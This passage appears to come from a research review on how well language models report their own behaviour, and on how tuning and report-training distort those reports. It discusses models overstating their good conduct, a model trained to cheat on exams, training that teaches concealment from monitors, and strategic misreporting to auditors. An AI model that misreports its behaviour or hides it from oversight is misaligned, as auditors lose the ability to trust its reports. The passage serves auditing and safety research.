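Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, provide evidence that models can attach meaningful probabilities to at least some things. If so, a general inability to do this does not explain why the numbers in a self-report might be poor. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each had a disease. In a separate conversation, where the model could not see its earlier number, they asked it to choose what to do. They then tested whether a roughly rational decision-maker who believed the stated probabilities could have made those choices.

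Such a decision-maker's choices should contain no information about the disease beyond the stated probability. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of disease for two groups of patients but orders further tests mainly for the group that turns out to be ill. Its choices then reflect information missing from the stated probability. To detect this, the researchers predict the disease from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the choice together. If adding the choice improves the prediction, the stated probability was incomplete.

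A model that wrote random numbers and acted at random would pass this test, so the paper adds another. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are worth more when the patient is ill. The test doesn't assume how much the model values each outcome and only checks whether some fixed set of values would make the choices fit the probabilities.

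Yamin and colleagues found that the stated probabilities left out information that influenced the models' decisions, but that the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. Written probabilities can therefore be closely related to what a model does. The probabilities in this study, however, describe a patient's risk, which a model can estimate well without knowing how often it would itself break a rule. This difference fits the survey results, in which models described the public much better than they described their own imitation of it.

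### Where the flattering reports might come from

Ignorance alone does not explain why models tend to report better conduct than they show. It would explain why self-reports fail to track behaviour, and the trivia results show that such failures are common. But a model with no information about how often it misbehaves must base its answer on something else, and that source must favour low rates of misconduct.

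Human text is one possible source of these errors. People tend to describe themselves favourably, and much of their writing about AI assistants is about what an assistant should do. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a shared picture of assistants from such text, and that neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. This would explain why models from different labs make similar errors. On PropensityBench, the average of the other models' self-reports had the same signed error as a model's own report.

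Preference tuning could produce the same agreement, because the labs penalise similar behaviour. Raters who dislike misconduct may also dislike an assistant that says it would misbehave in 40% of cases. The reward-hacking reports fell when the prompt named the misconduct, which fits this explanation. But a model that had only learned from human text how people respond to accusations might react the same way.

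A comparison with base models would help separate these causes. If the flattering shift comes from human text, it should already appear when a base model continues a conversation in which someone asks an assistant about itself, whereas a shift caused by preference tuning should appear or grow after tuning. Blandfort and Pawar tested no base models, and their term "frontier bases" refers to a single tuned model run with and without reasoning. Naphade and colleagues compared only models that had received further training. Kirchhof and colleagues included a base version of Gemma 3 12B, but they used it to generate answers for checking their measure and did not test how well it describes itself.

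## Comparisons of models before and after tuning

When a tuned model reports what it might say, it may leave out an insult because tuning taught it to, or because the base model would have left it out too. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the same model at different stages of training. The two most useful series of measurements track how varied a model's poems are and how closely its answers follow a requested distribution. Both use harmless tasks, so they can show at which stage reports diverge from behaviour, but not whether tuning filters disfavoured options out of the reports.

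### Poems and random choices, stage by stage

Zhang and colleagues used Tülu 3 70B, whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of tuning. The model started as Llama 3.1 70B Base and went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They had each checkpoint continue poems under several prompts and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of continuations.

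The base model scored 45.4%. Under the direct prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Under the distribution prompt, it stayed near 30% at all three tuned checkpoints. The lists were about a third less varied than the base model's poems by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and lost little variety afterwards. DPO halved the variety of ordinary answers without narrowing the lists, so preference tuning is probably not the main reason why reports on harmless subjects are less varied than the base model's output. Even for ordinary answers, about 70% of the loss up to DPO came at the supervised stage, which uses no preference comparisons and so is not directly exposed to the raters' typicality bias.

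The figure of one third is rough because Zhang and colleagues use a single base-model score as the reference for every prompt. This compares the tuned model's lists with the base model's poems in general, not with lists from the base model. If the base model's lists were less varied than its separate poems, part of the loss would come from the list format. The score could also stay steady even if tuning had sanitised the range of poems.

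The lists stayed stable between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, while the model's behaviour became half as varied. Lists that described this behaviour would have narrowed too, so the stability is only partly good news for an auditor.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested OLMo 2 7B at the same kinds of training stage, using the plain single-answer request from the paper's GPT-4o experiment. The table gives the average total variation distance from the five target distributions.

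| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Distance from the target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Here DPO adds about as much error as supervised fine-tuning. But each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, and nobody ran DPO directly on the base model, so the increases show when the error appeared, not how much each method would add alone.

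Supervised tuning can be enough to increase a model's average distance from the target distribution. Mistral 7B v0.3's average rose from 0.20 to 0.45, although its public description mentions supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF. Llama 3.1 8B, which did go through RLHF, had a smaller increase, from 0.19 to 0.34. Tuning reduced the distance in some cases, such as on the 70/30 target, where Llama's fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

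The same paper includes a small test of reports before and after tuning, in which the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B wrote lists of twenty answers for the five targets, with one worked example to show the base model the format. The base model's lists were 0.08 from the target on average, and the tuned model's were 0.06. Tuning therefore moved the lists slightly closer to the requested distribution, although it moved the model's single answers further away. As in the GPT-4o experiment, the prompt had already stated the target distribution, so the result shows that the model could write out a given distribution before tuning, but not that either version could describe its own habits.

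### Turning the update up and down

Comparing a base model with a tuned one usually changes the prompt as well as the weights. For the OLMo 2 series, the researchers gave the base model three worked examples, because base models do not reliably follow bare instructions, and gave the tuned checkpoints an ordinary chat prompt. A further experiment removed this difference. Let θ_base and θ_tuned be the weights before and after tuning. The tuning update is

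τ = θ_tuned − θ_base,

and the researchers ran the model with the weights θ_base + ατ for several values of α. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the released tuned model, and 1.25 pushes the weights a quarter further in the same direction. Every version received the three-example prompt.

| Scale of the update (α) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, supervised update: distance from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
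| OLMo 2: probability of the favourite answer | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full tuning update: distance from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: probability of the favourite answer | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

With the prompt held fixed, the collapse deepens as the update grows, which is good evidence that the change in weights causes the collapse. The prompt still matters for some models. Tuned Qwen2.5 was 0.540 from the target with its chat prompt and 0.459 with the fixed prompt, so the change of prompt accounts for about a quarter of the gap in the ordinary comparison. For OLMo 2, changing the prompt made almost no difference.

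More training alone does not have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, made by training the same base model on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text, was 0.168 from the target, slightly closer than the base model.

The values beyond 1 need more caution, because they describe a model that nobody trained and that may behave abnormally for other reasons. Still, one of them shows that a larger supervised update can produce nearly the same score as adding preference tuning. OLMo 2 with 125% of its supervised update is 0.410 from the target, and the released DPO checkpoint is 0.411 from it. A score of this kind is therefore weak evidence of which sort of training a model has had.

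### Lost variety or removed errors

In 2024, Lake and colleagues argued that most of what tuning removes is poor answers, which challenges the assumption so far that the base model's variety is worth keeping. They compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on open questions, many about disputed topics. On the disputed questions, the chat model's answers were about twice as similar to one another as the base model's, but they were eleven times as long, and GPT-4 judged them far more helpful.

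Lake and colleagues drew five base-model answers for each chat answer to see what the chat answers left out. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer covered. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. Some were useless, such as a block of data in answer to an ordinary question. On yes-or-no questions, most base answers took one side, while most chat answers presented both. Lake and colleagues concluded that tuning had moved the variety once spread across different answers into each individual answer.

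*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) supports part of this. It compares a model's entropy, which measures how unlikely the model's own text is on average under the model, with its log loss, which measures the same for text that people wrote. In a well-calibrated model the two are equal. In base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, entropy was too high and rose as the text grew longer, because one odd word leads to others. On ordinary prose, large models were hardly better calibrated than small ones. Some of the 45.4% that Llama's 70B base model scored on poems may therefore come from text that had become incoherent, and a report that lost only that text would have lost nothing of value.

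But Cao and colleagues also found that instruction tuning lowers entropy and raises log loss, and that the largest tuned models end up with too little entropy. Tuned models give less probability to things people actually write, so tuning does more than remove errors. Some of the increase in log loss may reflect style, since an assistant's prose differs from the Wikipedia passages and amateur stories in the test.

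Even if the quality-control explanation is right, it gives an auditor little reassurance. A judge of helpfulness would give an insulting letter a low mark, so the insult would count among the poor answers that tuning was right to remove. Developers want bad answers removed from behaviour, but an auditor needs to know whether the same training removes them faster from the model's report of its behaviour than from the behaviour itself. Lake and colleagues measured only behaviour. They found no sign that tuning suppressed particular viewpoints, but they tested models of at most 7 billion parameters on two sets of English questions and warned against drawing broader conclusions.

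### The missing comparison

The experiment that would answer the auditor's question needs four numbers for a disfavoured option d: its rate in behaviour and its probability in the report, each before and after tuning. The effect of tuning on the report's error is then

D(d) = [q_after(d) − π_after(d)] − [q_before(d) − π_before(d)].

Subtracting the base model's error from the tuned model's error avoids attributing to tuning a mistake that the base model already made. Economists call this a difference in differences. The numbers in the next table are invented, and the last column gives the reported rate as a share of the true rate.

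| Invented case | Before: behaviour, report | After: behaviour, report | D, in percentage points | Share reported, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning causes the omission | 20%, 20% | 3%, 0% | −3 | 100%, 0% |
| The base model already omits the insult | 20%, 0% | 3%, 0% | +17 | 0%, 0% |
| Tuning causes an omission that D misses | 20%, 16% | 3%, 0.1% | +1.1 | 80%, 3% |
| A harmless option that also became rare | 20%, 16% | 3%, 2.4% | +3.4 | 80%, 80% |

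An auditor who saw only the tuned model would find the same omission in the top two rows, though tuning caused it only in the first. The third row shows a weakness of D. When the insult appears in only 3% of letters, the report can understate it by at most 3 points. If the base model understated it by 4 points, D is positive even when the tuned model reports almost none of it. The share reported does not have this problem, and it falls from 80% to 3%. A study should give both D and the share reported, and average q over many lists so that a single list that happens to omit the insult does not set the share to zero.

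The last row again includes a harmless option, such as a letter in rhyme, to control for rarity. In the invented numbers, the model's self-report tracks how often it writes in rhyme but no longer tracks how often it writes insults.

The main obstacle to these comparisons is that a base model may not follow the request. Asked without examples for five letters and their probabilities, it may write a forum post about landlords instead. The Llama lists show that a single example can fix the format, but examples also influence the content. If the sample list contains something offensive, the base model will probably imitate it, and if the list is entirely polite, the model may leave out insults because of that. Lake and colleagues' results suggest how strong this influence can be. They gave Llama 2 a prompt with three sample exchanges and a set of instructions, which told it to avoid toxic content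 and included a polite refusal. On one set of questions, the similarity between its answers rose from 0.11 to 0.24 without any tuning, more than half of the way to the chat model's 0.34. Comparing a tuned model with a base model prompted this way therefore doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of tuning.

The researcher could give every checkpoint the same sample list, on an unrelated topic such as the weather, and repeat the measurement with and without an unpleasant item in the list to see whether the result holds. The rule for sorting responses should have a category for text that isn't a letter, since the base model will write a lot of it.

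Alternatively, the comparison could start after supervised fine-tuning, when the model already follows instructions. Measuring the change from there to DPO would isolate preference tuning, and both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 have the necessary checkpoints. But this comparison would miss any filtering introduced by supervised fine-tuning, which may well have occurred, since the poem lists had lost their third by then. Scaling the update could fill this gap. With one fixed prompt, a researcher could measure q(d) and π(d) at each value of α and see whether they fall together or whether the insult disappears from the lists while it is still common in the letters.

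### Behaviour trained in and out again

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) comes closest to this experiment, but it starts from finished models. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1, some on wrong answers to trivia questions and others on insecure code. Both kinds of training are known to make models harmful well beyond trivia or code. To reverse this, the researchers retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models were and how harmful the models rated themselves, on scales from 0 to 1.

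| Models | Harmfulness, before and after retraining | Self-rating, before and after retraining | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71, 0.43 | 0.62, 0.14 | −0.20 |
| Insecure code | 0.39, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.23 | +0.02 |

The self-ratings clearly responded to training. Across fifteen versions of the models, their rank correlation with harmfulness was 0.79, much higher than the near-zero correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's prediction test, perhaps because the differences between versions were large. But in the trivia models, the self-rating fell much further than the harm did. Most of the remaining harm was in the two smaller models, which averaged about 0.55 after retraining, compared with 0.18 for the full GPT-4.1. The smaller models seem to have learned to call themselves harmless while they were still harmful.

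The size of this effect is hard to judge because Vaugrante and colleagues scored the worst of ten responses to each prompt but averaged the self-ratings. If every response is either harmless or fully harmful and all prompts carry the same risk, a worst-of-ten score of 0.71 means that about 12% of single responses are harmful, and a score of 0.43 means about 5.5%. The rate of harm would then have fallen by a little over half, rather than by the 39% drop in the scores. The self-rating fell by 77%, so there would still be a gap, though a smaller one. The self-ratings are also general ratings of character, not probabilities for particular responses, and the retraining was supervised. The code models showed no such gap, so the full comparison still needs to be run, and this result is a reason to run it.

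Asking a model directly how training changed it seems to work badly. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned variants of two open models and measured how far each variant's compliance with harmful requests had moved from the original's. They then asked each variant whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Without special training for the task, the variants answered correctly 12.9% to 31.8% of the time, depending on the model and the test set, compared with 33.3% for guessing. To answer, a model has to know about a predecessor it has never observed. With the difference in differences, researchers ask each version only about itself and do the subtraction themselves. The original models had also been through alignment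 training, so the study doesn't show how that training affected their reports.

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) may be a better starting point, because it provides a planted behaviour with a known rate at each stage. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on exam questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. Hints turned a correct answer into the planted one 26.1% of the time in the original model and 70.3% of the time after the training to cheat. The researchers then tried several ways of suppressing the cheating.

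| Method of suppression | Cheating rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent (training that makes the cheating responses less probable) | 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a reward for the true answer and a penalty for the planted one | 6.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9% |
| PEARL, a form of reinforcement learning that also starts from half-finished cheating responses | 2.0% |

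He and colleagues built these models to study suppression, but a researcher could also ask each model how often it would follow the hint. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning cheat at nearly the same rate, so a difference between their reports would suggest an effect of the kind of training rather than a difference in behaviour. The gradient-ascent model still cheats on almost half of the questions, so if it reported a rate near zero, its training would have changed its report far more than its behaviour.

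## What happens when the report is trained

Language models report their own behaviour badly, so a developer might train them to do it better. Another developer might train a model to write more varied lists because users like them, without considering auditors. Both kinds of training affect the report directly, whereas ordinary preference tuning probably affects it mostly through generalisation.

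Goodhart's law is the usual reason for caution about trained reports. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them to control the economy, and people now apply the idea to any measure that becomes a target. A measure is useful because it normally changes with the thing it measures. Training on the measure rewards anything that improves it, even if the thing being measured stays the same. How useful a trained report is to an auditor therefore depends on what the training rewards.

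### Three possible rewards

Suppose a model writes a civil letter to the landlord in 90% of samples and an insulting one in 10%, so π = (0.9, 0.1).

A developer who wants variety could reward the entropy of the report, H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x), which is highest when every option has the same probability. The report (0.5, 0.5) then gets the highest reward, 0.693 nats, whatever the model does, although its KL divergence from the behaviour is 0.368. A model that insulted one landlord in a million would maximize its reward with the same report, so an auditor could not use the reports to tell the two models apart. A judge that instead measures variety by comparing the texts of the letters may score five civil letters in different tones as highly as a list that includes an insulting one.

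A developer who wants accuracy could use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the report states the true probabilities. With the logarithmic score, the developer samples a letter from the model and rewards the report with log q(x), where q(x) is the probability that it gave to that kind of letter. The expected score is

Σ π(x) log q(x) = −H(π) − KL(π‖q).

The KL term is zero when the report equals the behaviour and positive otherwise, so the honest report receives the highest reward as long as the behaviour stays fixed.

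| Behaviour (civil, insulting) | Report | Entropy of the report | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.325 | −0.325 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.056 | −0.470 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |

But training can also change the behaviour itself, and the term −H(π) rewards more predictable behaviour. A model that corrects its reported rate of insults from 1% to 10% gains about 0.14. If it then stops insulting landlords and reports that, it gains another 0.325. An auditor would welcome this change, but a model that insulted every landlord and reported it would also score 0. The score pushes the more common behaviour towards 100%, so a model that insulted 60% of landlords would gain by insulting the rest. Harmless variety, such as the occasional letter in rhyme, would tend to disappear too.

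If raters judge the reports, training favours sanitised distributions. Checking a report takes many samples from the model, and raters normally see only the report, so they can reward it for reading well but hardly for being true. The earlier calculation, in which a penalty of 0.3 points removed most of the insults from the lists, applies in full here because the raters score the lists themselves.

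A real training run would probably mix these rewards, so the result depends on how strongly the scoring rule rewards honesty about rare behaviour. The Brier score, another proper scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true rate of insults is 3%, a report of 0% is penalized on average only 0.03², or 0.0009, more than an honest one. A rater penalty of 0.3 for the honest report would far outweigh that. Under the log score, the extra penalty for reporting 0% is infinite in principle, but training needs a floor on q. With a floor of one in a million, the extra penalty is 0.28, so the log score protects rare options much better than the Brier score but only roughly offsets the raters' penalty if both count equally.

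### Training for calibrated confidence

Proper scoring rules, such as the one Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950, are common in forecasting. Weather forecasters can't affect the weather, so they can improve their expected score only by forecasting better. A model that forecasts its own answers also produces them, so training could also improve its score by making those answers easier to predict.

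Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, dealt with this problem for questions that have a right answer. Their method trains a model to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, less the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence is q = p. With that confidence the reward is p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

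Without the reward for correctness, a model whose answer has probability p of being right could expect at most −p(1 − p), which it would get by reporting p honestly. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then earn −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that large models trained only for calibration may learn to give such deliberately wrong answers. The log score has the same problem even with the reward for correctness, because the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average and the deliberately wrong one would still earn 0. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded scoring rule, such as Brier's.

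Rewarding good behaviour separately could also work for landlord letters, by giving the model a reason to be predictably civil rather than predictably rude. But the Brier score barely penalises a report for leaving out a behaviour that occurs 3% of the time. A log score with a probability floor of one in a million is also bounded, but the reward for a good answer would need to be about 14 points, instead of 1 with the Brier score, to always outweigh the gain from predictability.

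Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions. For many of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Calibration error in the next table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence.

| Training | Accuracy on this kind of question | Calibration error on it | Calibration error on six other datasets |
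|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier to supply the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the error on unfamiliar questions was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1. The separate classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the answers were right, did nearly as well. The trained confidence may therefore come largely from the question and the answer, which an outsider can also read, and need not involve knowledge that only the model has.

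An auditor also needs to distinguish a model's confidence that an answer is correct from how often the model gives that answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time should report near-zero confidence that the answer is correct and a 100% frequency of giving it. Training a model to report its confidence accurately does not ensure that it reports the frequency accurately. The same limit applies to *RL-ARC* (2026), a successor that keeps the Brier reward and also uses the confidence the model states while reasoning.

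### Training lists of answers with probabilities

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this reward to lists, which look much more like answers to a distribution prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B to write three different answers with a confidence for each, and rewarded it for the number of correct answers, less the average Brier score. On a set of medical cases, ten lists of three contained about eight different diagnoses on average. Thirty separate answers from a model trained to give one diagnosis contained about four. (These figures come from versions trained without the confidence term.)

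The list-trained model found more of the correct diagnoses, so the added variety was useful. The reward tied variety to correctness, which an entropy bonus would not do. But the Brier term covers only the answers in the list, so it does not penalize the model for leaving out an unlikely answer. Including one takes one of three places that a likelier answer could fill. Puri and colleagues describe the result as a model that lists its most likely answers, without any guarantee that these cover a given share of the probability. That is reasonable for a doctor with room for three diagnoses, but if an auditor is looking for a behaviour that occurs 3% of the time, the same reward would train the model to omit it.

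Training did not stop the model from giving confidences that added up to 1. On trivia questions with missing information, the right answer was in the model's list less than 30% of the time, so its three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 1. The top answer's calibration error was 0.31, against 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. Similarly, in a printed medical example, the model ranks pneumonia above bronchitis in its reasoning but gives both 0.30, after giving tuberculosis 0.40, for a total of exactly 1. Better numbers would have earned a higher reward, but the model seldom or never tried them during training, so it could not learn from them. When a model reports probabilities for five letters, a total of 1 implies that it never writes anything other than those letters.

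Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) avoided that implication in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* by including an option for everything else. They asked the model for all plausible answers and a "None of the above", and gave a reward of −1 to any report whose probabilities did not add up to 1. For Qwen3 4B, calibration error on open-ended questions fell from 0.33 before training to 0.09 after it. After training with a single confidence, it was still 0.25, so considering the alternatives evidently helps a model judge its main answer.

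It is less clear whether the training improves the probabilities reported for the other options. The reward appears to score only the most probable option and whether the probabilities sum to 1. If so, a model could move 3% from an insulting letter to "None of the above" without lowering its reward. A catch-all option is a problem even when the developer scores every option. A report of 90% civil, 7% hedging and 3% "other" could be accurate about the landlord letter and still hide that the 3% is insulting, which is what the auditor wanted to know. Auditors who allow such an option should ask what it contains, or set the categories themselves.

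### Training reports on the model's own behaviour

The right answers in these experiments come from outside the model. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) instead used the model's own samples as the standard. The researchers collected several answers to the same question, each with a statement of uncertainty, and calculated how much the answers varied on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave more weight in training to statements close to that figure.

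The training signal applies only to the words that state the uncertainty, with the answer held fixed as context. This setup rewards statements that match the variation in the group of answers and removes the direct reward for making the answers more predictable. Training could still affect the answers indirectly, because the same weights produce both the answers and the statements.

On mathematics problems, the gap between the average stated uncertainty and the average measured variation fell from 0.53 to 0.02 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 0.60 to 0.04 for one with 7 billion. This is a large improvement in the average, but a model could also close the gap by stating the same uncertainty for every question. The ranking test doesn't rule this out, because it compared stated uncertainty with correctness rather than with variation, and Shi and colleagues point out that a model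 can be stable but wrong. The stated uncertainty also reflects only how much the answers vary, so a model that alternated between civil and insulting letters could give the same figure as one that alternated between prose and rhyme.

In their comparison of ways to measure variation, measures based on general similarity of meaning scored options A and B in a multiple-choice question as nearly the same answer, and so understated the disagreement. On one benchmark, replacing them with a measure that distinguished the options reduced calibration error from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.11. This matters for audits because an insulting letter may differ from a civil one by a single sentence. If the training target counts the two letters as nearly identical, the model learns to report that its letters hardly vary.

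Blandfort and Pawar found that models' self-reports were weak without training, then trained models on actual rates from the models' own records. They used yes-or-no questions about attitudes and behaviour in 151 categories. For each category, they calculated how much more often a model affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". This gap differs between models, so general knowledge about AI assistants is little help in predicting it. Each training example contained a few questions of one kind, a prompt to estimate how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes", and the measured number.

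The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories that the training left out.

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Shift in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
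| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Every model's reports improved, so models can learn facts about their own behaviour. But the training also changed that behaviour. Qwen's reports matched the original model, which supplied the training numbers, better than they matched the trained model. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama, whose behaviour shifted the most, but their printed figures for Llama show the opposite, possibly because the two correlations were swapped.

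When a developer measures a model and then trains it on the measurements, the training changes the model slightly, so the measurements no longer describe it. This is called a fixed-point problem. Repeating the cycle helps only if the model changes less each time. Gemma came close to a stable point after one round because its behaviour hardly changed. The training used ordinary supervised examples and did not reward predictability, so a developer who avoids the log score's incentive to be predictable can still change the behaviour by accident.

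Some of the apparent gains came from the altered behaviour. On DiscrimEval, the test of biased decisions, the correlation between Llama's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.22. Predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama behave more like the others. The difference, 0.09, is only a rough estimate of what Llama learned about itself, because correlations do not strictly subtract. For Gemma, the difference was 0.29.

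The gains did not generalise widely. After the same kind of training, self-reports on sycophancy became more accurate for DeepSeek but less accurate for Gemma and Llama. On PropensityBench, where models had denied that they would use forbidden tools, the correlation for Gemma's self-reports stayed at zero, though Llama's rose from zero to 0.35. Accurate reports on harmless yes-or-no questions are therefore weak evidence that a model reports accurately on the disfavoured options.

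Another run trained the models to predict features of a single reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation of its self-reported rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that the information needed to predict one reply is already present when the model processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the output. A rate across many situations, they suggest, is not present in that processing, so training can only add it as a memorised fact. They propose checking whether a simple classifier can predict a model's rates from its internal activations while it answers.

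### Training the behaviour to match the description

A developer can also close the gap by training the model's outputs to match a stated distribution. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to produce one random number from a distribution specified in the prompt, using a method they call Calibration Fine-Tuning. One version trains the model on numbers drawn from the distribution. The other trains it to match next-token probabilities calculated from the distribution.

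Both versions minimise a log loss, but the prompt supplies the distribution that the model's output has to match. The log score is unsuitable for self-reports because it rewards a model for making its own behaviour more predictable. That incentive is absent here because the model cannot change the target.

The training used 24 families of distributions. On 12 other families, the typical distance between the models' samples and the target fell by a factor of two to four for most models. The training also affected responses to requests with no specified distribution, such as naming a random city. There, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

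This could help with questions like the dice rolls, where the model described the task correctly but not its own behaviour. It does not teach a model to report what it does. For an auditor, the main concern is that training on numbers can broaden a model's behaviour on unrelated requests. Baldelli and colleagues measured cities, animals and foods, but their main experiments did not measure harmful or biased answers. If the same narrowing had made such answers rare, broader sampling might bring some of them back, and rates measured before the training would be out of date.

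### Rewarding honesty apart from the task

OpenAI's confession training, published in December 2025, addresses the penalty for unpleasant reports. The model first completes a task, then writes a confession, an account of whether it did what it should have done. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the task. In the landlord example, a list would lose no points for containing an insult, so the reason for sanitising it would disappear, at least in that part of the training.

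The separation matters because penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal it, as Baker and colleagues found in March 2025. A developer who retrained a model whenever its report mentioned an insult would penalise the report in a similar way. The model might then insult fewer landlords or just mention fewer insults, and the developer couldn't tell which from the report alone.

A judge can check a confession against the transcript because it covers one answer the model has already given. Judging the honesty of a reported distribution requires samples, since it describes answers not yet given. Removing the penalty also does not supply missing information, so a model that readily admits to insults might still be unable to estimate how many it writes.

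### Safeguards and how far researchers have tested them

Scoring reports only against fresh samples from the current model would stop training from rewarding an outdated description. Shi and colleagues come closest to this, basing the target on repeated samples from the model. They also keep the training signal away from the answers, which is essential because fresh samples alone would still reward predictable behaviour. The method needs many samples to capture rare behaviours. With ten samples per report, a behaviour that occurs 3% of the time appears in only 26% of the groups, and in the rest a report that omits it scores higher than an honest one. An honest report still scores higher on average under a proper scoring rule, but a one-in-a-thousand behaviour would appear in just 1% of the groups. The rare-event estimates of Angell and colleagues could supply targets for such behaviours when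 the developer has the model's weights.

Another safeguard is to keep the auditor's prompts out of the training data, so that the model cannot memorise acceptable reports for them. Blandfort and Pawar held out their 40 categories, on which the trained reports did well, and evaluations of a different kind, on which they mostly did not. The results of Damani and colleagues on unfamiliar datasets are consistent with this. If the audit prompts are very different from the training prompts, training may not improve the reports at all, but if they are very similar, a flaw in the reward will probably affect the audited reports too. Keeping prompts out also cannot stop an aversion learned elsewhere from affecting the lists.

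Measuring the behaviour again after training has the best support, since it is how Blandfort and Pawar discovered that their models had changed. It seems necessary whenever anyone trains a report. Re-measuring everything would make the report unnecessary, but an auditor could re-measure the behaviour on a random sample of prompts and rely on the reports for the other prompts only if the reports for the sample are accurate. The sample has to include disfavoured behaviours, because accurate reports about rhyming letters are weak evidence that reports about insults are accurate.

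The developer could also keep a copy of the model from before report training. Blandfort and Pawar used earlier versions of their models this way, and used other models to find out how much of an improvement was general. An auditor could compare both versions' reports with both versions' behaviour. If the trained model's reports match the old copy's behaviour best, they are out of date, as Qwen's were. If training improved the reports on harmless options but not those on disfavoured ones, something other than a lack of practice is limiting the latter. Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence, because the copy has already been through preference tuning and may omit the same insult.

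## Tests on models that have something to conceal

A model's report about itself can be false because the model lacks information, because training has discouraged some answers, or because of what the model expects to happen if it tells the truth. The third case is strategic misreporting. For example, suppose a model insults the landlord in 3% of its letters but tells an auditor that it never does, because it expects the truth to lead to retraining. To misreport strategically, a model has to recognise the question as part of an audit, know something about its own behaviour and have a reason to hide it. It also has to give a false account that stays consistent when the auditor asks again in a separate conversation.

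### Recognising an audit

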